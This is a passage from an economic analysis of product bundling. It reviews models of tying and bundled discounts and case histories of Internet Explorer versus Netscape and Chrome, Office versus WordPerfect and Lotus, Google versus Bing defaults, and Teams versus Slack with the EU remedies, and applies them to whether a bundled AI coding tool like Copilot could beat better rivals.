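These calculations assume that the rival's product is no better than the one in the bundle. If every customer valued the rival's product at about $19 more than the bundled one, the rival could earn $25 against the $100 bundle, as much as an equally good product would earn if there were no bundle. The average customer values each product at $50, so the rival needs a product nearly 40% better to make up for having only one to sell.

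Keeping the rival out isn't necessarily bad for customers. In this model, the rival charges almost the monopoly price, so customers gain little from its entry, which also costs money. At $80, 68% of customers buy the bundle, and many of them get a product they wouldn't have bought for $50. Kobayashi reports Timothy Brennan's finding that almost any outcome is better for society than entry without bundling, even one where the bundle keeps the rival out.

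#### A discount on the whole bill

A company can get a similar effect while still selling its products separately. Kobayashi describes another of Nalebuff's examples, in which a customer buys 50 units of a monopoly product at $50 each. The product costs nothing to make, so the monopolist earns $2,500. The customer also needs 20 units of a second product, which competing sellers supply at cost, $10 each.

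The monopolist then offers its main product for $49 to anyone who also buys the 20 units of the second product from it at $11. The customer now buys 51 units of the main product, which bring in $2,499, and the monopolist makes another $20 on the second product, so its profit rises to $2,519. The customer also gains, saving about $50 on the main product and paying $20 more for the second. But a competitor in the second product would have to charge less than its $10 cost to make up for the lost discount. Even a competitor that could make the product for $9 would lose the sale.

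The discount works because it applies to the whole suite, while a competitor can cut only the price of its coding tool. A company that buys Microsoft's $99 E7 suite for 50,000 employees, 5,000 of them developers, would pay $4.95 million a month for the suite and $95,000 for the developers' GitHub Copilot. A 2% discount on the suite, worth $99,000, would more than pay for Copilot. If Microsoft offered that discount only to companies that bought Copilot, the maker of an equally good tool couldn't match the offer even by charging nothing.

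### Bundles of products that cost nothing to copy

Adding one more program to a software package costs its owner very little. *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 2000) shows that large bundles of such products can be powerful even without network effects or economies of scale. This is because a seller can predict what a customer will pay for many products together much better than what they will pay for any one of them, as Bakos and Brynjolfsson had explained in *Bundling Information Goods*.

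Suppose a seller has 100 small programs. Each is worth between $0 and $1 to a customer, with every amount equally likely, and how much a customer values one program doesn't predict how much they value another. If the seller offers the programs separately, the best price is 50 cents each. Half of the customers buy each program, so the seller earns $25 per customer. But most customers value the whole collection at close to $50, because their high and low values nearly cancel out. If the seller charges $45 for the collection, about 96% of customers buy it and revenue rises to $43 per customer.

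A seller like this can add a program to its bundle and raise the price slightly. Most of its customers then already have the new program, so a company that sells only a competing version has to persuade them to pay again. Bakos and Brynjolfsson find that the bundler can take most of an established competitor's customers and sometimes drive it out of business. It can also discourage newcomers that have a better product or lower costs from entering the market. Single-product companies may then have less reason to innovate, while bundlers may have more.

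The advantage disappears if each program is expensive to supply. Suppose each one costs 40 cents per customer. Sold separately at 70 cents, the programs would earn a total profit of $9 per customer, because only people who value a program highly would buy it. The bundle would cost $40 to supply and could earn about $6 at best, since the seller would pay to supply programs to people who barely wanted them. AI coding tools have the same problem because inference makes them expensive to supply.

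### What customers gain from bundles

Companies in competitive markets tie products all the time, as Salinger (2023) points out in *Product Offering Complexity*, and most bundles have nothing to do with monopoly. Shops sell shoes in pairs because nearly everyone wants both, and newspapers sell all their sections together because selling each one separately would be a nuisance. A company with four products could offer 15 combinations, and one with ten could offer 1,023. Each combination it offers costs money to price, sell and support.

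In Salinger's model, which includes these costs, a bundle can leave every customer better off, even when some get a product they don't want. The threat of competition keeps the bundle's price down. A company in the model can also use tying to shut out a more efficient competitor. CCIA, the trade group that had opposed Microsoft's bundling two decades earlier, paid for this research.

Bundling can also correct a pricing problem that the economist Augustin Cournot described in 1838. If two monopolists sell products that people use together, each sets its price too high because it ignores the sales the other loses as a result. One company selling both products would charge less for the pair and earn more than the two monopolists combined. A platform owner with an editor, a code host and a coding agent has a similar reason to keep the total price down.

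A bundle may also save buyers some paperwork, but Kühn and colleagues argue that a bundle should get credit for a saving only if the company couldn't achieve it another way. Microsoft's customers already save that paperwork when they buy GitHub Copilot separately from the office suite. Technical integration is harder to judge, because an agent that shares an editor's debugger and terminal may work better than the same agent elsewhere. Under the buyer's rule, that improvement counts as part of the bundled tool's value.

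Kobayashi concludes that the models prove bundling can do harm but give no reliable way to weigh that harm against the benefits. Most of them assume a complete monopoly in at least one product and leave out the ordinary reasons for selling products together. In *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales*, Carlton and Waldman recommend that courts dismiss cases where the main product has competition. Microsoft's office suite competes with Google's, and its editor competes with JetBrains's, so the models probably exaggerate what Microsoft could achieve by bundling a coding tool.

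### Conditions to check

The models and the buyer's rule suggest five conditions that favour a bundled product over a better one. Evidence can confirm or rule out each one in a particular market.

| Condition | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Single-homing: customers use only one product of the kind | The shares of developers and employers that use or pay for two or more tools |
| A small quality gap | Whether the rival's extra value, measured on the buyer's own work, exceeds the extra price plus the switching cost |
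| Low marginal cost: serving one more user costs little | The cost of an additional user, including the heaviest users |
| Scale economies for the rival: it needs many customers to be viable | Its fixed costs, and how many customers the bundle puts out of its reach |
| Control of the point of access | Whether the platform owner can block, hide or slow down a rival's tool |

The results depend heavily on single-homing, meaning that each customer uses only one tool. In the example based on Whinston's model, the bundle drove out a tool worth $90 because customers had to choose between them. If they can use both, someone who already has the bundled tool, worth $60, would pay up to $30 to add the better one. The rival's running cost is $20, so it could charge $25 and make a profit.

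How much a rival needs scale depends on what else it sells. An independent company has to cover the whole cost of its coding tool from that tool's users. An AI lab also earns money from its models through chatbots and sales to other businesses, so it can lose many coding customers and still afford to develop the next model. The platform owner also needs to have so many of the potential customers that a rival can't survive without them. If a rival can survive on start-ups and freelancers who don't buy office suites, a bundle aimed at large companies will limit its growth without driving it out.

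Control of access can make the other conditions less important. A platform owner that could keep every competing agent out of its customers' code wouldn't need its own tool to be cheap or even nearly as good as its rivals'. Partial control also helps if using a rival means changing editors or giving up extensions. The value of control depends partly on who is buying. Ide and Montero (2016), in *Bundled Discounts and Monopolization in Wholesale Markets*, find that bundled discounts can shut out competitors only when buyers are disorganised and value the products differently. A large employer that negotiates for thousands of developers at once can ask for separate prices, or use a rival's offer to negotiate a better price.

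## Did distribution or quality decide the markets for browsers, office software and web search?

Distribution won Microsoft the browser market in the late 1990s, though only after its browser had become about as good as the leading one. Google later beat that browser with a better one that didn't come with Windows. In office software, quality and distribution both favoured Microsoft at about the same time, so economists still disagree about which mattered more. In web search, most people prefer Google, but its position as the default also keeps them from finding out how good the alternative is.

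| Contest | Quality gap | Cost of switching | Could people use both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, 1996–98 | Small from late 1996 | A slow download, and the effort of finding out what was available | Yes |
| Internet Explorer and Chrome, 2008–12 | Chrome ahead on most technical tests | A quick download | Yes |
| WordPerfect and Lotus 1-2-3 against Word and Excel, about 1987–97 | Microsoft ahead in the early 1990s, roughly level by 1997 | Hundreds of dollars, retraining and file conversion | Yes, but at the price of both |
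| Google and Bing, 2024 | Most users prefer Google, many only slightly | Less than a cent, by one estimate | Yes, but few do |

### How Internet Explorer overtook Netscape

At the start of 1996 most people browsed the web with Navigator, made by a young company, Netscape. Microsoft feared that programmers would write applications to run in Navigator instead of on Windows, its operating system. As in Carlton and Waldman's model, an add-on might replace the main product, so Microsoft had reason to fight for browser users even if it made no money from them.

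Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away and included it with Windows. It stopped PC makers from removing the obvious ways to open Internet Explorer and limited how they could promote Navigator. Many people got their browser from their internet provider, so Microsoft sought deals with providers too. The most important of these was AOL, a popular online service. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Negotiating Lessons From the Browser Wars* examines AOL's 1996 choice between the two browsers. Microsoft offered AOL a place on the Windows desktop, even though this would help AOL compete with Microsoft's own online service. AOL chose Internet Explorer and agreed to restrict its distribution of other browsers.

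The US government sued Microsoft in 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson gave the browsers' shares of use in his 1999 findings of fact (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006).

| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Above 80% | About 5% |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% |

*Microsoft relied on the January 1996 and November 1997 estimates. The other two rows come from AdKnowledge, which counted the advertisements that each browser displayed.*

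Microsoft's economist offered a survey in which Navigator's share held steady at 55% or 56% for much of 1997, while Internet Explorer took users from lesser-known browsers. Judge Jackson gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft's executives still believed that Navigator's share had once exceeded 80%.

Microsoft could gain share without winning over many Navigator users, because so many people were getting their first browser. The number of PCs in use doubled between 1995 and 1999 to 213 million, according to *Lessons from the Browser Wars* (2006). If Navigator had 80 million of the first 100 million users and 40 million of the next 100 million, its share would fall from 80% to 60% without anyone switching. In the second half of 1997, by Microsoft's figures, 57% of new users had Internet Explorer and 39% had Navigator.

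Quality mattered up to a point. Jackson found that Internet Explorer would have gained much less if Microsoft hadn't improved it until, by late 1996, the average user could see no significant difference between it and Navigator. But its gains sped up after version 3.0, which only came close to matching Navigator. This was months before version 4.0 began winning a significant number of reviews, so a superior product can't have started the shift. In 1998, Microsoft staff described version 4 as "fundamentally not compelling".

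Jackson didn't think including the browser with Windows was enough to explain the result either. PC makers could still supply Navigator, and demand for it stayed higher than demand for Internet Explorer well into 1998. He attributed much of the result to Microsoft's restrictions on PC makers and its deals with other distributors. American Action Forum, a policy institute, repeats his finding that Microsoft "paid huge sums of money" in making these deals.

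Price also helped Microsoft. Netscape went on charging for Navigator for years after Internet Explorer became free, according to the student project *Firefox Market Dynamics*. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta point out in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* that an extra copy cost Netscape almost nothing, but the company had to recover its development costs from browser sales. Microsoft could pay its browser developers with profits from Windows.

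### What Bresnahan and Yin measured

In *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice* (2010), Bresnahan and Yin compared the effects of distribution and quality on how quickly people adopted new browser versions and which brand they chose. Distribution with new PCs had a larger effect on both than technical improvements did. The study first appeared in 2005, and the blog post *Channels vs. Superior Product* (2006) quotes an interview in which Yin said that distribution, including Microsoft's restrictions on Netscape, was "twice as important" as technical progress for the speed at which browsers spread.

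That ratio describes the speed of adoption, so it doesn't mean that distribution accounted for two-thirds of Internet Explorer's market share. It also comes from a period when the two brands were often close in quality. A much better rival might have overcome the same disadvantage in distribution.

*Standard setting in markets* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2009) considers why Netscape's early lead didn't protect it. Network effects should have helped Navigator, since website developers prefer to build for the browser with the most users. Bresnahan and Yin attribute Navigator's loss of the lead to the growth in demand and the way browsers reached people.

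A later draft by Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice*, asks why people stick with a default browser. It considers three explanations:

- Downloading another browser takes time and effort.
- The products are so similar that even a small effort isn't worthwhile.
- People don't know what else is available, and finding out takes effort.

The researchers used online surveys that the Georgia Institute of Technology ran from 1995 to 1998. The survey servers recorded which browser each person was using, so the researchers could check whether people who believed they had the newest version were right. They concluded that the effort of finding out mattered far more than the other two explanations. This is surprising, because a 10-megabyte download took at least 46 minutes over a typical 28.8-kilobit-per-second modem of the time. However, they studied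 upgrades within one brand, and people choosing between Microsoft and Netscape may have behaved differently.

### What the courts decided

In April 2000 Jackson ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, tried to monopolise the browser market, and tied Internet Explorer to Windows. He rejected a claim that its contracts had illegally excluded Netscape from the market, because Netscape could still offer downloads, sell through shops and post disks to homes. In June he ordered Microsoft to split into two companies.

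In June 2001, an appeals court upheld the ruling that Microsoft had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly, but only for some of the company's conduct. The court condemned Microsoft's exclusive deals with internet access providers, its mixing of browser and Windows code, which made Internet Explorer hard to remove, and most of its restrictions on PC makers. It did not object to Microsoft giving the browser away. The judges overturned the ruling on attempted monopolisation and cancelled the order to break up the company. They sent the claim that Microsoft had illegally tied its browser to Windows back to the lower court, which was to weigh the harm of the tying against its benefits. The government then dropped that claim and settled.

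The economist Benjamin Klein defended Microsoft's methods in *The Microsoft Case*, arguing that consumers gained significantly from a free, integrated browser and that companies often compete by paying for distribution. The appeals court could accept much of this and still rule against Microsoft, because the case was about how Microsoft protected Windows. The court didn't have to decide whether Netscape would have kept its lead under fair competition, so its ruling doesn't establish how many users Microsoft gained through distribution.

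### How Firefox and Chrome beat the bundled browser

Once Internet Explorer had won, Microsoft moved its team to other projects and did almost no work on the browser for five years after 2001, according to *The Browser Wars*. Mozilla, a non-profit organisation that began as a Netscape project, released Firefox in 2004. People had to find and download it, but it offered tabs and pop-up blocking, two features Internet Explorer had been slow to add.

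Emergic's *Browser Wars Lessons* (2006) reproduces an April 2006 interview in which Yin predicted that Firefox wouldn't reach the mainstream until IT managers in large companies supported it. She also noted that most websites worked best in Internet Explorer. Company rules were an obstacle. Redmond Channel Partner's *Zona Research* (1999) describes a survey of 236 companies, 73% of which had a browser policy. Of those with a policy, 69% required Internet Explorer, which is about half of all the companies surveyed. Yet Firefox had roughly 30% of worldwide use by 2010, since people at home could install it without asking anyone.

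Google released Chrome in 2008, and it passed Internet Explorer in worldwide use in May 2012, according to the web-traffic firm StatCounter. *The rise of Chrome* compares the main browsers on a wide set of benchmarks of speed and features, and finds that Chrome had led on most of the common ones since its release. A survey of 254 users also found that the features Chrome introduced first tended to be those people considered most important. The study could not rule out a large contribution from Google's brand and marketing.

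Google had its own distribution. It advertised Chrome on its search page, which most web users visited often, and paid other software companies to offer Chrome with their downloads. Omidyar Network (2020) lists the pre-installed browser, search box and search engine among Google's advantages. Google later required makers of Android phones to pre-install Chrome along with its search and app store, as Brajeshwar's *Netscape vs Internet Explorer* explains.

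Chrome beat Internet Explorer on PCs even though Windows users already had a working browser from Microsoft and had to decide to install another. Pre-installation on phones can't explain this, because Google first released an Android version in 2012. Google made the decision to install Chrome easier by promoting it on its search page, and broadband had cut a 10-megabyte download to about 16 seconds at 5 megabits a second. Anthropic and OpenAI can likewise promote their coding tools in their chatbots.

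### Did Word and Excel win on quality?

In the 1980s, WordPerfect and the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 led their markets on PCs that ran DOS, Microsoft's text-based operating system. Microsoft also sold a word processor and a spreadsheet for DOS, so owning the operating system hadn't been enough to win. By the mid-1990s, after most PC users had moved from DOS to Windows, Microsoft's Word and Excel led both markets.

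Some economists feared that network effects could lock users into an inferior product, since people want software that can open their colleagues' files. In *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*, Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this happens and say they know of no real example. For their book *Winners, Losers & Microsoft*, they compared magazine reviews with market shares over time. According to a review by FEE, a free-market group, they found that Excel displaced Lotus 1-2-3 and Word displaced WordPerfect once Microsoft's products had the better ratings.

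The best evidence for their account comes from Apple's Macintosh. Microsoft didn't own the Mac's operating system, yet many of its applications succeeded there first. Excel appeared on the Mac in 1985 and on Windows two years later. Microsoft also lost some contests on its own system. The Independent Institute, which published the book, notes that the personal finance program Quicken stayed ahead of the heavily promoted Microsoft Money for years. AOL also kept growing after Microsoft put its own online service into Windows.

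The Mac results show that Microsoft could win without Windows, but Windows may still have helped it on PCs. Microsoft had Excel and Word ready for Windows by the end of the 1980s, whereas WordPerfect and Lotus didn't release Windows versions until 1991. Reviewers preferred programs that worked well on Windows, so a high rating could reflect Microsoft's early start as well as its skill at making spreadsheets. Novell, which owned WordPerfect for a time, later sued Microsoft for allegedly withholding features of Windows 95 that WordPerfect needed, but lost.

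The Office bundle makes the reviews harder to interpret. Microsoft launched Office in August 1989, combining Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to eWeek. A buyer who wanted Excel might buy the suite and get Word for little extra. Word's share would then rise partly because Excel was good. Comparing Word's reviews with its sales can't separate that effect from the effect of Word's own quality.

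By 1997 Microsoft's lead no longer depended on better reviews. Route Fifty's *Surprise! Look who's got the best suites* (1997) called the products' capabilities evenly matched but preferred WordPerfect and Lotus's Word Pro to Word 97. Word 97 had performance and stability problems in its tests. That year the Journal of Accountancy attributed Microsoft's overall lead to the many computers sold with Office already installed. Corel, which by then owned WordPerfect, said its suite outsold Microsoft's and Lotus's in shops. The claim is Corel's own, and Corel may have won those sales on price, but it suggests that Microsoft depended more on pre-installed copies than on customers who compared suites in shops.

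Switching was expensive by then. Corel's professional suite cost new users $449, and a company that switched also had to retrain its staff and convert old documents. Even users of different versions of Office had trouble exchanging files, and many people with Office 97 saved their work in an older format while they waited for colleagues and clients to upgrade. A company could have bought both suites, but it would have paid twice for much the same functions.

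The two accounts fit different periods. Better products and an early start on Windows explain Microsoft's gains around 1990, while pre-installed copies and switching costs better explain why it kept those gains in 1997 despite a poor version of Word. WordPerfect and Lotus had many loyal customers but were most vulnerable when a new kind of operating system made those customers reconsider software they already knew. Coding agents may have created a similar opening for Copilot's competitors, since developers had to learn a new way of working whichever agent they chose.

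### Does Google's default position hide a good rival?

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches and pays $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices. In 2024 a US court ruled that it was a monopolist and had behaved anticompetitively. Google says people choose it for its quality and can easily switch to another search engine.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested these explanations, with results first published in January 2025. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited Americans who used Chrome or Microsoft Edge on a computer. Of these, 2,354 installed an extension that recorded their searches, and 1,461 met the study's conditions and kept it installed for two months. About 96% of the 1,461 used Google at the start, and the researchers randomly assigned these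 Google users to four groups.

| Group | Participants | What the researchers did | Bing's later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Showed them how to change bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | 149 | Asked which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | 1,059 | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Default change | 136 | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 40% |

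*The 22% excludes participants for whom the researchers altered Bing's results. Shares are averages across people.*

Asking people to choose a search engine made little difference. Only 1.2% of Google users in the active-choice group switched to Bing, so most people stayed with Google because they thought they preferred it, rather than because of the effort of changing a setting.

Many of those preferences were weak and rested on little experience. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31% during the two paid weeks, while $10 raised it to 64% and $25 to 74%. Of the Google users who took the $10 offer, 33% kept Bing when they had to choose again without payment. The main difference between them and the active-choice group was that they had tried Bing. In an exit survey of people who kept Bing after the two-week trial, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got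 used to it (respondents could give both reasons).

Inattention had a separate effect. Nobody asked the default-change group to choose again after their two days, and Bing kept a larger share in that group than in the two-week group. This was partly because more people accepted the two-day offer, but even among those who earned the money, Bing's final share was higher in the default-change group, at 46% compared with 35%. When asked why they still used Bing, 42% of the default-change group said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred it.

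#### A better product that nobody tries

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of how people choose. In plain terms, it gives the share of users who leave the default as follows:

alternative's share = share of users who ever pay attention × share of those users who think the alternative is better by more than the switching cost

They estimated that 34% of users never consider switching, so an alternative that every user preferred could win at most 66% of them from the default. They put the switching cost at less than half a cent per two-week period. The second part of the formula depends on what people think of the alternative, so a good product gains nothing from quality that users don't know about.

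Before trying Bing, the typical Chrome user would have needed to be paid $3.20 to use it for two weeks. After trying it, they would have needed $2.99. Even this 21-cent drop matters, because so many people are close to indifferent between the two search engines. Many Google users had a mistaken idea of Bing, but people who started with Bing already knew what Google was like, so using it didn't change their opinion much.

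The researchers also made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of the results on each page. Participants noticed and rated Bing lower, and clicks on the top result dropped by 15 percentage points. Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size, though the true drop could have been as large as 9 points. Google users who saw the reversed results rated the relevance of Bing's links only slightly lower than they had before the trial, so they had already expected Bing to be nearly that bad.

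The model can also estimate what different rules would do:

| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Remove switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs | Bing's share rises from 11% to 24% |
| Show Chrome users a choice of search engines at installation | Bing gains 1.3 percentage points |
| Make Bing the default on every browser | Bing gains 39 points, but consumers lose the equivalent of $73 each per year |
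| Make Bing the default at first, then ask users to choose | Google loses 15 points, with almost no cost to consumers |

Without these obstacles, Google would still have about three-quarters of the market, so preference accounts for most of its lead. Bing's share, however, would more than double. People could easily use both search engines, but this helped Bing little because hardly anyone had a reason to try it. Only 6.6% of the participants did more than a tenth of their searches on an engine that wasn't their default.

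Google's default position rests partly on people's earlier decision to install Chrome. About 94% of the participants used Google in Chrome, a browser that doesn't come with Windows or with Apple's computers. Most of them had probably installed Chrome and got Google search with it. A popular product can create distribution for another one, even on a competitor's operating system.

The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than the average American adult, and people who take surveys for money may respond unusually well to a $10 offer. The experiment also left out phones, where changing a default may be harder. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google.

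The study's largest limitation for coding tools is that few participants seem to have signed up on employer-managed computers. Allcott and colleagues warn that this may have led them to underestimate how hard it is to leave a default that an institution sets. A developer whose employer has to approve each new tool may never get the kind of trial that changed many minds about Bing.

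## How did Microsoft Teams overtake Slack, and what did regulators do?

Microsoft Teams passed Slack in daily users in 2019, about two years after its launch. Companies with Microsoft's office suite got Teams at no extra charge but had to pay separately for Slack. People who expect Copilot to win through distribution cite this case more often than any other. It shows how fast a bundled product can spread, but it is weaker evidence that a bundle can beat a better product, because nobody has shown that Slack was better for most companies. European regulators secured binding changes in September 2025, more than five years after Slack complained.

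### The user counts

Slack launched its workplace chat service in February 2014, and many teams started on the free plan. Its users talk in channels, which are shared conversations about a project or subject. Microsoft launched Teams in March 2017 as part of Office 365, its subscription office suite for businesses. Teams combined chat with calls, video meetings and shared files.

| Announced | Slack | Teams |
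|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 10 million daily users | – |
| July 2019 | – | 13 million daily users |
| October 2019 | 12 million daily users | – |
| November 2019 | – | 20 million daily users |
| March 2020 | 12.5 million connected at the same moment | 44 million daily users |
| April 2020 | – | 75 million daily users |
| October 2020 | – | 115 million daily users |
| April 2021 | – | 145 million daily users |
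| October 2023 | – | 320 million monthly users |

*These are the companies' own figures.*

Microsoft and Slack counted users differently. Microsoft's daily figure was the number of users on the busiest day in a 28-day period. It counted anyone who sent a message, joined a meeting or opened a file, but not someone whose computer had only started Teams automatically. Its monthly figure also includes people who joined a single meeting in the month, so the rise from 145 million daily users to 320 million monthly users overstates the growth in regular use. Slack's figure for March 2020 leaves out people who used it only at other times of day.

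In October 2019 Slack had about 6 million paid seats, half its number of daily users. Teams has no comparable figure for those years because customers paid for it as part of a suite. Slack said that users at its paying customers actively used it for about 90 minutes each working day, whereas Microsoft's user count would include someone who only joined a ten-minute call.

Microsoft and Slack measured usage so differently that 13 million users for Teams and 12 million for Slack are too close to show which was ahead. The 20 million users that Microsoft announced in November 2019, before the pandemic, are stronger evidence that Teams had overtaken Slack.

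### Why Teams grew faster

Price gave Teams a large advantage. In 2020 Slack's cheapest paid plan cost $6.67 per person per month, or about $400,000 a year for a company with 5,000 employees. A small company could buy Microsoft's cheapest business suite, which included Teams, email and file storage, for $5 per person per month. If a company already had the suite, Slack had to be worth at least $6.67 a month more to it than Teams for each employee, and more still if it had to move employees from Teams to Slack.

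Microsoft also installed Teams along with its Office programs. It began including Teams in new Office installations in early 2019, and that summer it added Teams to existing ones unless an administrator opted out. Teams overtook Slack within months. But Microsoft hadn't published regular counts of daily users before then, so it's unclear from the timing how much of the growth came from these installations. Some of it came from Microsoft moving customers to Teams from Skype for Business, an older product. Those customers hadn't necessarily compared Teams with Slack.

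Integration with Office is harder to classify. Teams users could open a Word document beside a conversation and schedule a meeting from their Outlook calendar, which made Teams a better product for people who worked in Office all day. Some of that benefit came from good design, and some came from Microsoft's control over what a competitor's product could do with Outlook and Word.

The pandemic explains much of the size of Teams's lead, but not how the lead began. Teams gained 12 million daily users in one week of March 2020. On March 31, people spent 2.7 billion minutes in Teams meetings, three times as many as on March 16. Companies needed video calls immediately, and those with Office 365 already had Teams.

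Yet Zoom, which had no office suite to sell through, grew from about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. Zoom counted someone who attended three meetings in a day as three participants, so its figures aren't comparable with Microsoft's. Still, its growth shows that a standalone product could expand rapidly even when many of its users had a bundled alternative. Joining a Zoom meeting took little more than clicking a link, and guests didn't have to change their other software.

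Slack kept growing too. Its revenue rose 57% to $630 million in the year to January 2020 and 43% to $903 million the following year, while its paying customers increased from 110,000 to 156,000. Teams must therefore have gained most of its users from people who had never used Slack, much as Internet Explorer gained share from people getting their first browser. These figures don't show how many of those people would have chosen Slack if Teams had cost extra. In December 2020, Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, agreed to buy Slack for $27.7 billion. Slack wouldn't have fetched that price if Teams had driven it out of the market, but the sale ended its independence.

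### Was Slack the better product?

The best-known claim that the worse product won came from David Schellhase, Slack's general counsel, who called Teams a "weak, copycat product" in The Verge's *Slack files competition complaint against Microsoft in the EU* (2020). When it announced the complaint, Slack (2020) said it was confident of winning on the merits of its product. Many people who used both products agreed that Teams was worse, but Slack had a strong incentive to say so because it was asking a regulator to act against Microsoft.

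Customers' spending is better evidence. Slack's chief executive, Stewart Butterfield, said in 2019 that more than 70% of its 50 largest customers also used Office 365. Those companies could have used Teams at no extra cost and still paid for Slack, so they must have thought Slack was considerably better for at least some of their staff. But these companies all chose Slack, so we can infer little from them about the many Office customers that didn't.

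Teams was ahead of Slack for meetings. Slack's paid plans limited video calls to 15 people, while a Teams meeting could hold 250 in early 2020. A company that wanted both chat and large meetings had to add a service like Zoom to Slack, which meant another bill and another security review. Microsoft responded to the complaint by saying that Slack had suffered from its lack of video conferencing.

The better product therefore depended on what a company needed. Programmers who wrote to each other all day might reasonably prefer Slack, and a firm that had just sent 5,000 people to work from home might prefer Teams. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on workplace chat like the one in which Allcott and colleagues paid people to try Bing, so nobody knows how many Teams users would have preferred Slack after a fair trial.

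### Slack's complaint and the European case

Slack submitted its complaint to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, on 14 July 2020 and announced it eight days later. Slack accused Microsoft of illegally tying Teams to Office, installing Teams for millions of people, blocking its removal and hiding its true cost from business customers. According to Fortune (2020), Microsoft had been on good terms with the Commission's competition officials for about seven years before the complaint.

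The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023. That October, Microsoft began selling European customers suites without Teams for €2 less per person per month. Teams alone cost €5, so customers who replaced it with a rival saved much less than its standalone price. Microsoft began selling Teams separately from its suites worldwide in April 2024.

These changes didn't satisfy the Commission, which sent Microsoft its preliminary findings on 25 June 2024. It opened a second investigation the same day, after a complaint from alfaview, a German video-conferencing company. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*, the Commission believed that Microsoft was dominant worldwide in online office software for professional use, and that it had illegally tied Teams to that software since at least April 2019.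 The Commission believed the tie gave Teams a distribution advantage, reinforced by limits on how well competing products worked with Outlook, Word and the rest of the suite.

The Commission also suspected that tying Teams to Office helped protect Office itself from companies selling individual programs, as tying protects the main product in Carlton and Waldman's model. A customer that used Slack for its conversations and files might have found it easier to replace Word or Outlook later.

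In May 2025, Microsoft offered commitments that it called a "clear and complete resolution" of the Commission's concerns (Microsoft, 2025). After consulting competitors and customers, the Commission got Microsoft to widen the price gap by 50% for some suites, including those aimed at businesses. Slack and alfaview withdrew their complaints. The Commission made the final commitments binding on 12 September 2025.

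| Subject | What Microsoft must do in Europe | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Sell suites without Teams for appreciably less, and give suites with Teams no higher rate of discount | 7 years |
| Existing contracts | Give customers regular chances to switch to a suite without Teams | 7 years |
| Interoperability | Let competitors connect to certain Microsoft products, appear prominently in its main office programs, and embed the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint | 10 years |
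| Data export | Let customers take their Teams messages to a competing product | 10 years |

The price gap between suites with and without Teams lowers the net cost of switching to a rival. Suppose a rival chat service costs €8. With no gap, a customer who switches pays the full €8. A €4 gap reduces that to €4, and widening the gap by 50%, to €6, reduces it to €2.

The rule on discounts prevents Microsoft from getting around the price gap by offering large customers a better rate on the suite that includes Teams. The gap still shrinks when both suites get the same percentage discount. At 25% off, suites priced at €40 and €34 cost €30 and €25.50, which reduces the gap from €6 to €4.50.

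An independent trustee monitors the commitments, and disputes can go to fast arbitration. If Microsoft breaks the commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue without proving that it broke competition law. The Commission accepted the commitments without reaching a final decision on whether the tying was illegal, so the case gives only limited support to the claim that Teams won unlawfully.

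Microsoft applied the new prices worldwide from 1 November 2025. It also set a €1 gap for F3, a suite for frontline workers such as shop staff, although the commitments didn't require one.

#### Did unbundling change anyone's share?

There is no good public evidence that selling suites without Teams changed how many people use Teams. In October 2023, Microsoft announced that Teams had 320 million monthly users. The first European suites without Teams went on sale that same month, so the count is too early to measure their effect. It is also a worldwide total, which doesn't separate European customers, who got the choice first, from everyone else. A useful test would compare European companies whose contracts came up for renewal soon after the change with similar companies whose contracts still had years to run.

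The effect was probably small at first. By 2023 many companies had years of messages in Teams and staff who knew how to use it, and a saving of €2 a month wouldn't have covered the price of most competing products. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Teams Settlement Offer Ends EU Abuse Probe* (2025) reports that rivals and customers raised no serious objections to the later offer. They may have thought the terms were fair, or preferred modest terms soon over better terms after several more years of litigation.

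### The US and UK inquiries in late 2026

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026. It is deciding whether Microsoft has "strategic market status", a designation that lets the CMA write rules for the largest technology companies. The CMA asked businesses whether bundling, default settings or poor interoperability limited their choices. On 16 October it proposed to designate Microsoft. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

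The designation wouldn't cover developer tools as a category. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists the five activities it would cover:

- operating systems for personal computers
- office suites
- security software
- operating systems for servers
- relational databases, which store information in linked tables

Designation would impose no rules by itself. The CMA's plan for possible further work includes AI features in office software, and the regulator intends to examine whether rivals can compete with Copilot, according to The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft's business software over competition concerns* (2026). "Copilot" here probably means Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant. Microsoft replied that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work alongside competing services.

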